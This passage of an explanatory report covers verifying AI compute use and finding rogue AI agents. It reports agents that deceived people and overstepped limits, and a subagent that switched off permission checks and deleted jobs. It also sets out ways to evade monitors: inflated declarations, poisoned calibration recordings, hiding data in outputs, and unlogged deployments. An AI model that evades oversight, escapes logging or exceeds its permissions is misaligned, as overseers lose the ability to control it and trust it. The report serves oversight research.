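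The other way is to estimate from the chips' power draw how many operations they performed, and cap the number allowed per declared operation. The strictest cap, one operation for each declared one, rules out recomputation and makes training substantially less efficient. It suits inference (running a finished model to get answers) much better, because inference normally involves no recomputation. But the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the memory traffic and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it noticed that throughput changed by 1% to 2% with the time of day. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the covert computation possible under a given power trace, instead of estimating the exact amount.

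### Declarations that absorb hidden work

An operator can also hide work by overstating how much compute its declared jobs used. If a secret job uses 200,000 chip-hours and the operator overstates a legitimate job by the same amount, the residual is zero. A zero residual therefore doesn't rule out hidden work, and inspectors who check only the residual will have no reason to investigate.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate a declaration. The operator can claim to have run a job more times than it did, submit code containing useless calculations that the chips never performed, or declare an inference job whose answers are predictable without running the whole model. Inspectors can search for near-duplicates to counter repeated claims, and demand the model's intermediate results as well as its answers to counter predictable ones. Useless calculations are the hardest to deal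 with, because inspectors would need a compiler or an AI model to recognise code that contributes nothing to the result, and some legitimate code is inefficient.

Ambiguous measurements allow a subtler way to hide work. Suppose the power reading from one server fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while the reading from a second server fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but the first actually did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A. The operator can produce all the work it declared and has an equal amount of secret work left over. Baker and colleagues would require operators to assign jobs to servers in a roughly efficient way, which would make the false declaration unacceptable as written.

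### Re-running a sample of the declared jobs

The most direct way to test a declaration is to re-run part of the declared work. The operator stores the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model, and inspectors re-run random segments on a small cluster that both sides trust. If 3% of the declared segments never ran, the probability that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Catching invented jobs this way takes little compute, provided that the operator can't fake a segment convincingly, and it reduces the error in declared use.

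No sample from the operator's list, however large, will include an undeclared job. Re-running sampled jobs helps detect undeclared work only by making the "verified declared use" term of the balance more reliable.

The method also requires a cluster that two rival states would both trust with their code, and nobody has yet built one to the necessary standard. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial re-running needs one to five years of development. Repeating a job exactly is difficult too, because AI chips introduce small random differences. But in some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, these differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

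### Recognising work from a chip's power draw

Sensors on the chips can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the declaration. Most researchers have trained classifiers on labelled sensor readings to distinguish AI training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that such classifiers had reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

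Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since run those tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collecting readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. According to a later summary by Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne, their classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it detected one disguise it had not been trained on only 43% of the time. A classifier of this kind is weakest against disguises its makers didn't think of.

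Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector with temporary access to the code record the chips' power draw while they run approved jobs, and later flag any reading that departs from those recordings. This is a ceiling check, which looks for activity beyond what is expected, and here the recordings define what is expected.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to detect undeclared work on a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip. A probe clamped around a power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of this work only, then used further recordings to set a threshold that about 5% of five-second windows of declared work would exceed. An alarm went off when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

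The operator in the experiment tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with text generation and running both at once. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between bouts of text generation, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These are good results for a check built without examples of training, but they come from one chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adjust its tactics to the check.

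The check depends heavily on the recordings of approved work. Kimpson changed them to find out how it fails:

| Recordings used to fit the model | Recordings used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, text generation, idle | Text generation, idle | Caught all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | An alarm was already on when 164 of 188 episodes began | On for 99.97% of idle time |
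| Text generation | Text generation, idle | Missed all 188 episodes | None |

In the middle row, the model flags idle chips because it has no recordings of them. The monitor is useless, but the constant alarms make that obvious. In the last row, the model scores the idle recordings as so unusual that the threshold has to be set above them. Training then scores below it, and nothing alerts the inspector to the failure.

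An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while the inspector records the windows used to set the threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to the original 340, about 5% of the total, made the monitor miss every window of one kind of hidden training.

One remedy is to run some known training and confirm that the monitor flags it. This would expose the monitor in the last row, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not the one with the 18 corrupted windows, which still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing hidden training. Inspectors therefore need to be sure what the chips are doing during the recordings, which is much the same problem the check was supposed to solve.

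Measuring a whole building's power use would take far fewer sensors than measuring each chip's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this approach and estimates what it would cost an operator to hide a training run, but it uses simulated power traces. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier would not show whether a chip doing inference ran the approved model or a forbidden one.

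Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a physical limit, which seems harder to fake than a power reading and could probably be built with existing technology. They would wire chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the much larger amount of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the limit applies to every job, declared or not. However, new training methods that need less communication could get around the limit, and it could hinder legitimate services, such as video generation, that send more data than text does.

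### Hardware receipts

A chip could also issue signed records of what it ran. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes the data going in and out. This processor would sign claims about the chip's work without revealing the details. The enclosure would erase the secret signing key if anyone tried to open it.

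Receipts could support a claim that something didn't happen, such as that no model above a certain size was ever trained on a given set of chips, but only if the operator can neither run a job without a receipt nor throw a receipt away. Baker and colleagues outline how a chip could enforce this by starting only with approved software that always issues receipts. The chip then can't do work without creating a record, much like the permission service for agents' tool calls in the previous section.

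The design by Petrie and colleagues is still a proposal. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) states that current commercial AI chips have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor their own use. NVIDIA and other companies already sell chips with some of the needed parts, such as hardware features for confidential computing, and AISI has used such features in a pilot to run private safety evaluations. But Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Baker and colleagues think that most existing AI chips probably have flaws that a state could exploit and nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until the old chips are replaced, even a complete set of receipts from new chips would leave out whatever ran on the old ones.

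### Auditing what cloud providers supply

Many users of AI chips rent them, so a cloud provider's records are another source of evidence. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which a provider reports how much computation it supplied to each large customer. The provider would calculate this as:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

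The provider would then add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export control agency or an accredited auditor. Where it can't measure utilisation, it would use a default value, which brings back the shared error described above.

Such an audit could start within about a year, because it needs no new hardware. It would be good at finding a customer who rents far more than allowed, but poor at finding work that the provider wants to hide. The provider produces both the allocation logs and the bills, so it can leave a job out of both. Customers could also stay under the limit by splitting their work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

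### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden job is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. For this reason, the device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sits on every data link between a cluster and the outside world.

The device first removes places to hide a message. It overwrites the optional fields in each packet's header with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the contents. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility and show that a declared job produced it.

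Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. Glass splitters in the optical cables give each side its own copy of the relevant signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors.

Sampling is much more powerful here than in re-running, because the sample is drawn from all the traffic that crossed the wire. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, that is 96%. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the amount of traffic.

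Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that the operator has no other way to communicate with the cluster, so somebody has to guard the building against hidden cables and radio transmitters.

The largest remaining leak is in the cluster's legitimate output. When inspectors re-run a model, its answers may differ slightly from the originals for innocent reasons, and an operator could hide data in those differences at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making the model's answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the leak.

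Some hidden work needs almost no output. A secret job might run for weeks to answer a yes-or-no question, and the operator could signal the answer by faking a hardware failure. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device blocks only the export of results, and that finding the work itself requires other measurements inside the cluster. The device would complement the chip-hour balance well, since the balance is too coarse to exclude small jobs and the device makes it harder to benefit from large ones.

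### Clusters that are missing from the balance

All of this assumes that the inspectors know the total capacity. An undeclared cluster is missing from every term of the equation, so the equation can balance at every known site while thousands of chips run elsewhere.

The capacity figure can be wrong if inspectors count fake hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to count. In a chip-hour balance, such replicas would pass as idle chips. If 500 of the 10,000 chips in the example were replicas, they would make up 360,000 of the 500,000 idle chip-hours, and the residual would stay the same while 500 real chips ran somewhere else. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that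 idle chips work, for example by switching them on and having them prove their identity with a built-in key.

The search for undeclared clusters has to start with evidence other than the operator's declarations. Chip sales are a promising source because relatively few companies make advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government keep a register of exported chips, pick serial numbers at random, and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. Both approaches have difficulty with chips that changed owners before a register existed.

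Finding undeclared data centres is harder. Infrared images can reveal one by its heat, but heat and power use can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An operator could also put a data centre underground or divide the chips among ordinary-looking sites. Baker and colleagues place more hope in whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a secret project of that size would give inspectors many potential sources, though automation may reduce the number of people involved.

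### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar balance for decades. For each part of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement error limits this balance too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times that amount. Inspectors at such a plant can't rely on the annual balance alone, so they also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

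Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA concentrated on verifying material at the sites that states had declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that this reliance on routine inspections of known facilities contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. More accurate measurements at the declared sites would have made little difference, because Iraq had not declared the secret work.

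The IAEA then began to ask whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors visit more places and collect environmental samples. The agency now assesses each state as a whole, using many sources of information about its nuclear capabilities. Baker and colleagues adapted their four tasks from an IAEA framework, which is why two of the four concern undeclared activity.

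Undeclared computing is harder to detect afterwards than undeclared use of nuclear material. If somebody secretly takes plutonium from a stock, inspectors can weigh the stock the next year and find that some is missing. A chip looks the same after a month of forbidden training as after a month of idleness, so if no sensor was running at the time, inspectors can't check how those chip-hours were used. Secret nuclear work can also leave distinctive particles on walls and equipment, whereas secret training gives off the same heat as permitted training and produces a file that the operator can copy.

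Chips are easier to inventory than plutonium because inspectors can count them. Some of the plutonium in a processing plant is dissolved in liquids or stuck in pipes, so even the total amount is uncertain. With chips, most of the uncertainty is about how the operator used them.

The amount of computation that matters also shrinks over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given AI capability, so a residual of 278 chips that inspectors can safely ignore this year may be enough for a serious violation a few years later.

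## How can a company find AI agents running without its knowledge?

A company can find hidden work in its own data centres more easily than an inspector from a rival state could, because the company owns the chips, runs the software that serves its models, and pays the bills. But it can still lose track of its agents, since an agent with a shell and a cloud account can start other agents.

The evaluation organisation METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, whether or not they are doing any harm. In an April 2026 update on the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered it at least somewhat plausible that a model would start a rogue deployment just to finish a task, for example to get around a permission or a rate limit.

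The update describes three forms that hidden agents could take. A client is a program that uses privileged access to send requests to the company's existing model servers. A private copy is a full copy of the model running on its own chips inside the company. An outside copy runs on someone else's machine after the model has sent its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Each form leaves traces in different records, so a company that checks only one kind of record may miss the other forms.

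### What METR concluded about four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how each company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

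METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality, had gaps in coverage, and could be disabled or fooled.

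METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Both of those limits depend on the company already looking. Something has to prompt an investigation, so METR's conclusion is much less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody suspects. The conclusion also covers models that are now most of a year old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

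The terms of the pilot weaken the findings somewhat. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without any announcement, so readers can't tell from the published list of four participants whether a fifth withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on its earlier arrangements.

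### A register of agents can't reveal an unregistered one

A sensible first step is to keep a register of approved agents and attach a monitor to each. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, 2025) similarly proposes that companies set out who may use their most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, and that a dedicated team oversee that use.

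Suppose a company has 300 registered agents and confirms every morning that all 300 have a working monitor. This is a floor check, with the register as the expected set. If 12 unregistered agents are also running, the result is still 300 out of 300. A rogue deployment is one that nobody at the company knows about or has approved, so it won't be in the register.

Monitoring registered agents can help if one of them starts a rogue deployment, because the launch may appear in a transcript that the monitor reads. Anthropic thinks it somewhat likely that its monitors would catch at least one attempt before a persistent rogue deployment did other serious damage. But it rates monitoring as only a weak protection here, partly because a single successful launch could have serious consequences. Once the new agents are running, their activity may never enter the monitored transcripts.

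*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, describes a similar case at Anthropic, where one employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitors. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and the subagents weren't monitored either. People at Anthropic found out because one of the subagents deleted a large number of other jobs.

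An employee had started the first agent, so this was at most a borderline rogue deployment. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It now has controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. How Anthropic found out is more worrying than the deletion, because subagents that broke nothing might have gone unnoticed.

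### The denominator problem

Coverage is the share of all activity that a monitor examines, so it depends on how somebody counted "all activity". Suppose a company's model servers produce 500 billion tokens in some period. The logs contain 492.5 billion of them, and the monitor reads 492 billion. The team that runs the monitor works from the logs, so it calculates:

reported coverage = 492 / 492.5 = 99.9%

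The servers' own count gives a lower figure:

true coverage = 492 / 500 = 98.4%

The monitor missed 8 billion tokens. Half a billion of those were in the logs and count against the reported figure. The other 7.5 billion were never logged, so the figure leaves them out.

Some of the missing tokens have an innocent explanation. If 5.5 billion came from jobs that the company knowingly exempted from logging, such as speed tests on meaningless text, 2 billion remain unexplained. That is only 0.4% of the 500 billion total, but an agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces just 4.32 million a day. The unexplained tokens could account for about 460 such agents if the total is one day's output, or about 15 if it is a month's.

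Reported coverage would not change if the residual grew. If unlogged agents produced another 10 billion tokens, true coverage would fall to 96.5%, but reported coverage would still be 99.9%. Worse logging can also raise reported coverage. If the logs lost the half billion tokens the monitor hadn't read, reported coverage would rise to 100%.

The 98.4% figure would be the probability that the monitor sees a rogue agent only if the monitor missed tokens at random. Anthropic gives a limited argument for treating its own gaps this way. When it asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, the model didn't mention the real ones. Anthropic therefore considers the gaps more like a fixed reduction in the monitor's detection rate than a hole that the model would reliably exploit.

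The argument is reasonable for a registered agent that misbehaves during its ordinary work. It is weaker for a rogue deployment, which can end up outside the logs simply because of how it started. The subagents that deleted the jobs were unmonitored, and nothing suggests that they had planned to avoid monitoring.

A residual of 2 billion tokens also doesn't prove that unknown agents are running. The servers and the logs may count retries differently or cut off their totals at different hours, and a 0.5% error in the servers' total would be 2.5 billion tokens, more than the residual. The figure for exempt jobs needs checking too. If it comes from the job owners' estimates, an overestimate can mask hidden activity, just as an inflated declaration can in the accounting balance for chips.

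### Five lists to reconcile

To find unregistered agents, a company has to start from lists that exist whether or not anyone registered the agents. Companies already keep at least five such lists for other reasons, mostly to manage costs and security.

| List | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | A client whose requests never reach the logs | Private copies and outside copies, which don't use the company's usual model servers |
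| Running jobs | A private copy on the company's chips | Extra work inside an approved job, and machines that the job scheduler doesn't manage |
| Cloud bills | Rented machines that no team recognises | Machines that the company owns, machines that somebody else pays for, and small sums on a large bill |
| Credentials issued | A key or account with no current owner | Agents that use the credentials of a real employee or service |
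| Network connections | Contact with unfamiliar addresses, and unusually large transfers | Agents that stay inside the network, traffic to approved sites, and anything an outside copy does after it has left |

The lists are most useful together. Suppose the company sorts the 2 billion unexplained tokens by credential and finds that 1.9 billion went to a key from a project that closed in the spring. The network records show which machine has been using the key, and the job list shows what started on that machine and when. If the machine isn't on the job list, the cloud bill may show who rented it. The token count alone would have shown only that something was wrong, but with the other records an investigator could settle the case in an afternoon.

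Confirming that a company issued every credential in use does not show whether someone is misusing one. According to the security blogger's commentary, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models. They could reach Mythos Preview with it for about two weeks. The contractors were people, but the same check applies to agents. If the key was genuine, confirming that Anthropic had issued every key in use would not have exposed them. Someone would have had to compare how the key was being used with what its owner was supposed to be doing. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting it.

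A copy running outside the company is the hardest to find, because it uses none of the company's servers, chips, accounts or network. The company's best chance is to notice the transfer. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect. After the transfer, the company depends on outsiders to find the copy, such as a cloud provider that notices an odd customer or a victim who traces an attack.

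People disagree about how much an outside copy would matter. In April, Anthropic considered the stakes limited because it thought Mythos Preview would struggle to pay for computing power, avoid detection and use its position to cause major harm. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) rejects this reasoning for the company's newer models and argues that there is no reason to presume an escape would not be quite bad. METR's finding that agents were poor at strategy and stealth supports Anthropic's view of the models in use early in the year. But the argument depends on a weakness that developers are steadily removing, so it is a poor reason to delay building ways to detect such copies.

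Most of the lists also share a weakness because they are stored on systems that the company's agents may be able to reach. A cloud bill is less exposed because another company writes it. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which Rein takes as a sign that current agents are still relatively bad at concealment.

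Anthropic's update doesn't describe a routine reconciliation of these lists. To catch persistent rogue deployments, Anthropic relies partly on chips being valuable. Many of its staff might notice unwanted chip use through their work, and a moderate number could notice high volumes of unwanted privileged requests. Anthropic rates this protection as weak, which seems right. It would probably be stronger if one person had to explain the residual every week, because when many people could notice a problem, each may assume that someone else has approved the work.

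### Published coverage figures and their denominators

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

A much lower estimate of monitoring coverage followed in October. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe three weeks inside OpenAI, spent largely on estimating how much of the company's agent activity its monitors covered. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. That leaves 6% to 25% unmonitored, at least 60 times OpenAI's figure.

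Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI was describing coding agents in March, while the outside estimate was for agents in general, in the system as it stood on or before July 21. Agent use may also have grown faster than monitoring. But a reader who knew only the March figure would have thought that almost nothing was left to monitor. Even after seeing the codebase and internal documents and interviewing about a dozen staff, Rein and Kaufman gave a range 19 points wide.

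OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring, and the exercise didn't measure the new system. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability from the exercise that affects its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

Anthropic publishes sampling rates instead of a single coverage figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains these rates, which thezvi quotes:

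| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | All, but only the reply |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5%, only the reply |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding harnesses | 25%, with the prompt |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2%, with the prompt |
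| All traffic | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

A second monitor also reads everything that the reply-only monitor flags. These rates are more informative than a single percentage because they show which traffic is monitored least. According to the security blogger's commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

A low sampling rate is less of a problem for long runs. If a monitor independently picks each request with a 25% chance, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one request in a run of 10. If it picks each request with a 0.2% chance, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one in a run of 100 and an 86% chance in a run of 1,000. An agent that works in many short runs could therefore do a great deal before a monitor read any of it.

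The denominators are still vague. The main rates apply to "most internal users" and "the most common" harnesses, and Anthropic excludes some non-coding use, though it logs most of that. In April, Anthropic wrote that its setup covered the majority of agentic usage, but in August, as thezvi quotes it, it wrote "large amounts of agentic usage".

thezvi argues that Anthropic should never exempt any category completely, and should give every output at least a small random chance of review. This would be a cheap way to remove predictable gaps within the logs. It would not help with agents that are missing from the logs.

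Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in its search for past break-ins. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which time period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. This was a good question to press, because the fourth incident, from January, was in a run outside that set.

### What companies should report

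*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective monitoring is overall at OpenAI or Anthropic from what the two companies have published. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions) that reach human reviewers, the share of those the reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks realistic, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

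The first recommendation would have exposed the difference between OpenAI's coding agents and its other agents. But a company could follow its wording and still use the logs as the denominator, reporting 99.9% for each type of deployment. It would help to also require companies to state where the total came from and how much of an independent total they couldn't explain.

GovAI is right to emphasize the whole process, because high coverage is of little use if a later stage discards what the monitor finds. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. Anthropic's April update does include one small test of this, in which staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. Four passed the second stage, which discards 95% of what one of the monitors flags, but five cases are too few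 to give a reliable rate.

The real cases in the update are more worrying. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, who review about 50 cases a week. Anthropic thinks this happened because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Both incidents would still count as monitored in any coverage figure.

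OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It also shows only that the monitor catches known problems, not whether it misses problems that employees haven't found.

Rein links to an OpenAI report of a case in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. A company that reported only the time to detection would leave out most of the time the agent had to act.

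### Anthropic's changes in August and METR's review

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. It acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would address the case of the deleted jobs fairly directly.

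The wider monitoring is an improvement, but "most other forms" is again unquantified, and monitoring more known uses doesn't reveal unknown ones. Some security changes in the same announcement should do more against rogue deployments. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. These limits apply to any program on the network, whether or not anyone knows it exists. Anthropic also expanded its recording of activity on the machines themselves, which gives it another list to reconcile.

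METR staff reviewed Anthropic's August assessment in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

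Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's own report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but had no independent records to search for agents the company had missed. Such a search would require access more like Rein and Kaufman's at OpenAI, along with the server counts, bills and network records that neither company has published.

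## How much extra activity remains unseen after a search?

A company that has collected its transcripts, bills and network records still has to find the unwanted activity in them. In most searches, an AI model checks every transcript for each item on a list of bad behaviours, such as leaking a password or editing a test. This list is another expected set and, like an antivirus program's list, it covers only what somebody thought to add.

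This limit also applies to some searches that look open-ended. *TraceDance* (2026) analysed 20,000 real sessions of the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, using software to group them by subject and type of task, which could reveal unexpected kinds of task. But the behaviours it reported came from a predefined catalogue, with entries such as blaming the environment for a failure that the agent caused, so it could not reveal kinds of behaviour outside that catalogue.

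### Reading without a list

People can instead read transcripts and write down anything odd. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues recommend doing this before building any automated search. They advise picking transcripts of different lengths and scores, including successes that took suspiciously few steps.

A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so people can't read everything and an AI model has to do most of the reading. To find extra activity, a reviewer can ask the model, "What did the agent do that the task did not need?" This is a ceiling check because it compares the agent's actions with the task rather than with a list of offences. It relies on the model's judgement instead of exact matching. A more cautious version keeps the list but adds an "other" category, where each entry needs an explanation. Dubois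 and colleagues suggest this as a way to discover new patterns. They also advise making the model cite the relevant part of the transcript, because models sometimes report content that isn't there.

The answers will include thousands of retries and stray file listings, so the next step is clustering. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close. A model then names each group, and people read a few transcripts from each. In its *Docent Agent* guide, Transluce, the research lab that makes the transcript-analysis tool Docent, suggests repeating the process within each group until the categories are specific enough to act on.

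Clustering is much better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. If 300 agents retry a download and one uploads a contract, the upload may end up at the edge of a large group about file transfers, where nobody reads it. The sample instruction in Transluce's guide is to look for "prevalent" failures, which makes sense for improving a product but would exclude a single break-in. Reviewers looking for extra activity should also read the descriptions that fit no group well.

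Summaries can also omit the evidence. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) groups conversations by a model's summary of the user's goal. Such a summary would probably leave out an extra action, since the action wasn't part of the goal. The paper also notes that when a model invents its own labels, shuffling the data changes the labels, so a single pass shouldn't be used to decide which categories exist.

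Open-ended review can also miss behaviour that a list would catch. *LOGOS* (2025) compared its clusters with a known list of agent failures. Two failures on the list, conversation resets and withheld information, had no matching cluster. Eight clusters, including one for mishandled credentials, matched nothing on the list. This is a good reason to use both methods.

Reviewers also need to decide when to stop adding categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) tests whether new categories still appear in material that had been set aside. If none appear, the existing categories probably cover the common kinds of behaviour. But the study used descriptions from research papers, so the test could reveal only behaviours that somebody had already noticed and published.

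### What these reviews have found

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first public example, a fault in a benchmark called InterCode. Docent identified software packages that the agent tried to use but that weren't installed. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Docent also picked out a run in which GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly, began to produce nonsense about "chestnut facts". This was harmless, but it is hard to imagine anyone listing it beforehand as a behaviour to check for.

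The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Staff read a sample of failed runs and noticed that one model kept submitting refusals instead of flags. When they then measured how often this happened, they found that the model had used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and that in at least 30% of those attempts it never engaged with the task. To someone who saw only the pass rate, this would have looked like inability.

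AISI's method was less suited to finding extra activity. The manual sample contained only failed runs, but an agent that does its job and something else usually passes. The automated scan covered the agents' comments but not their tool calls, so it would have missed any extra action an agent didn't mention. AISI also acknowledged that the scan's labels came from a "predefined closed set".

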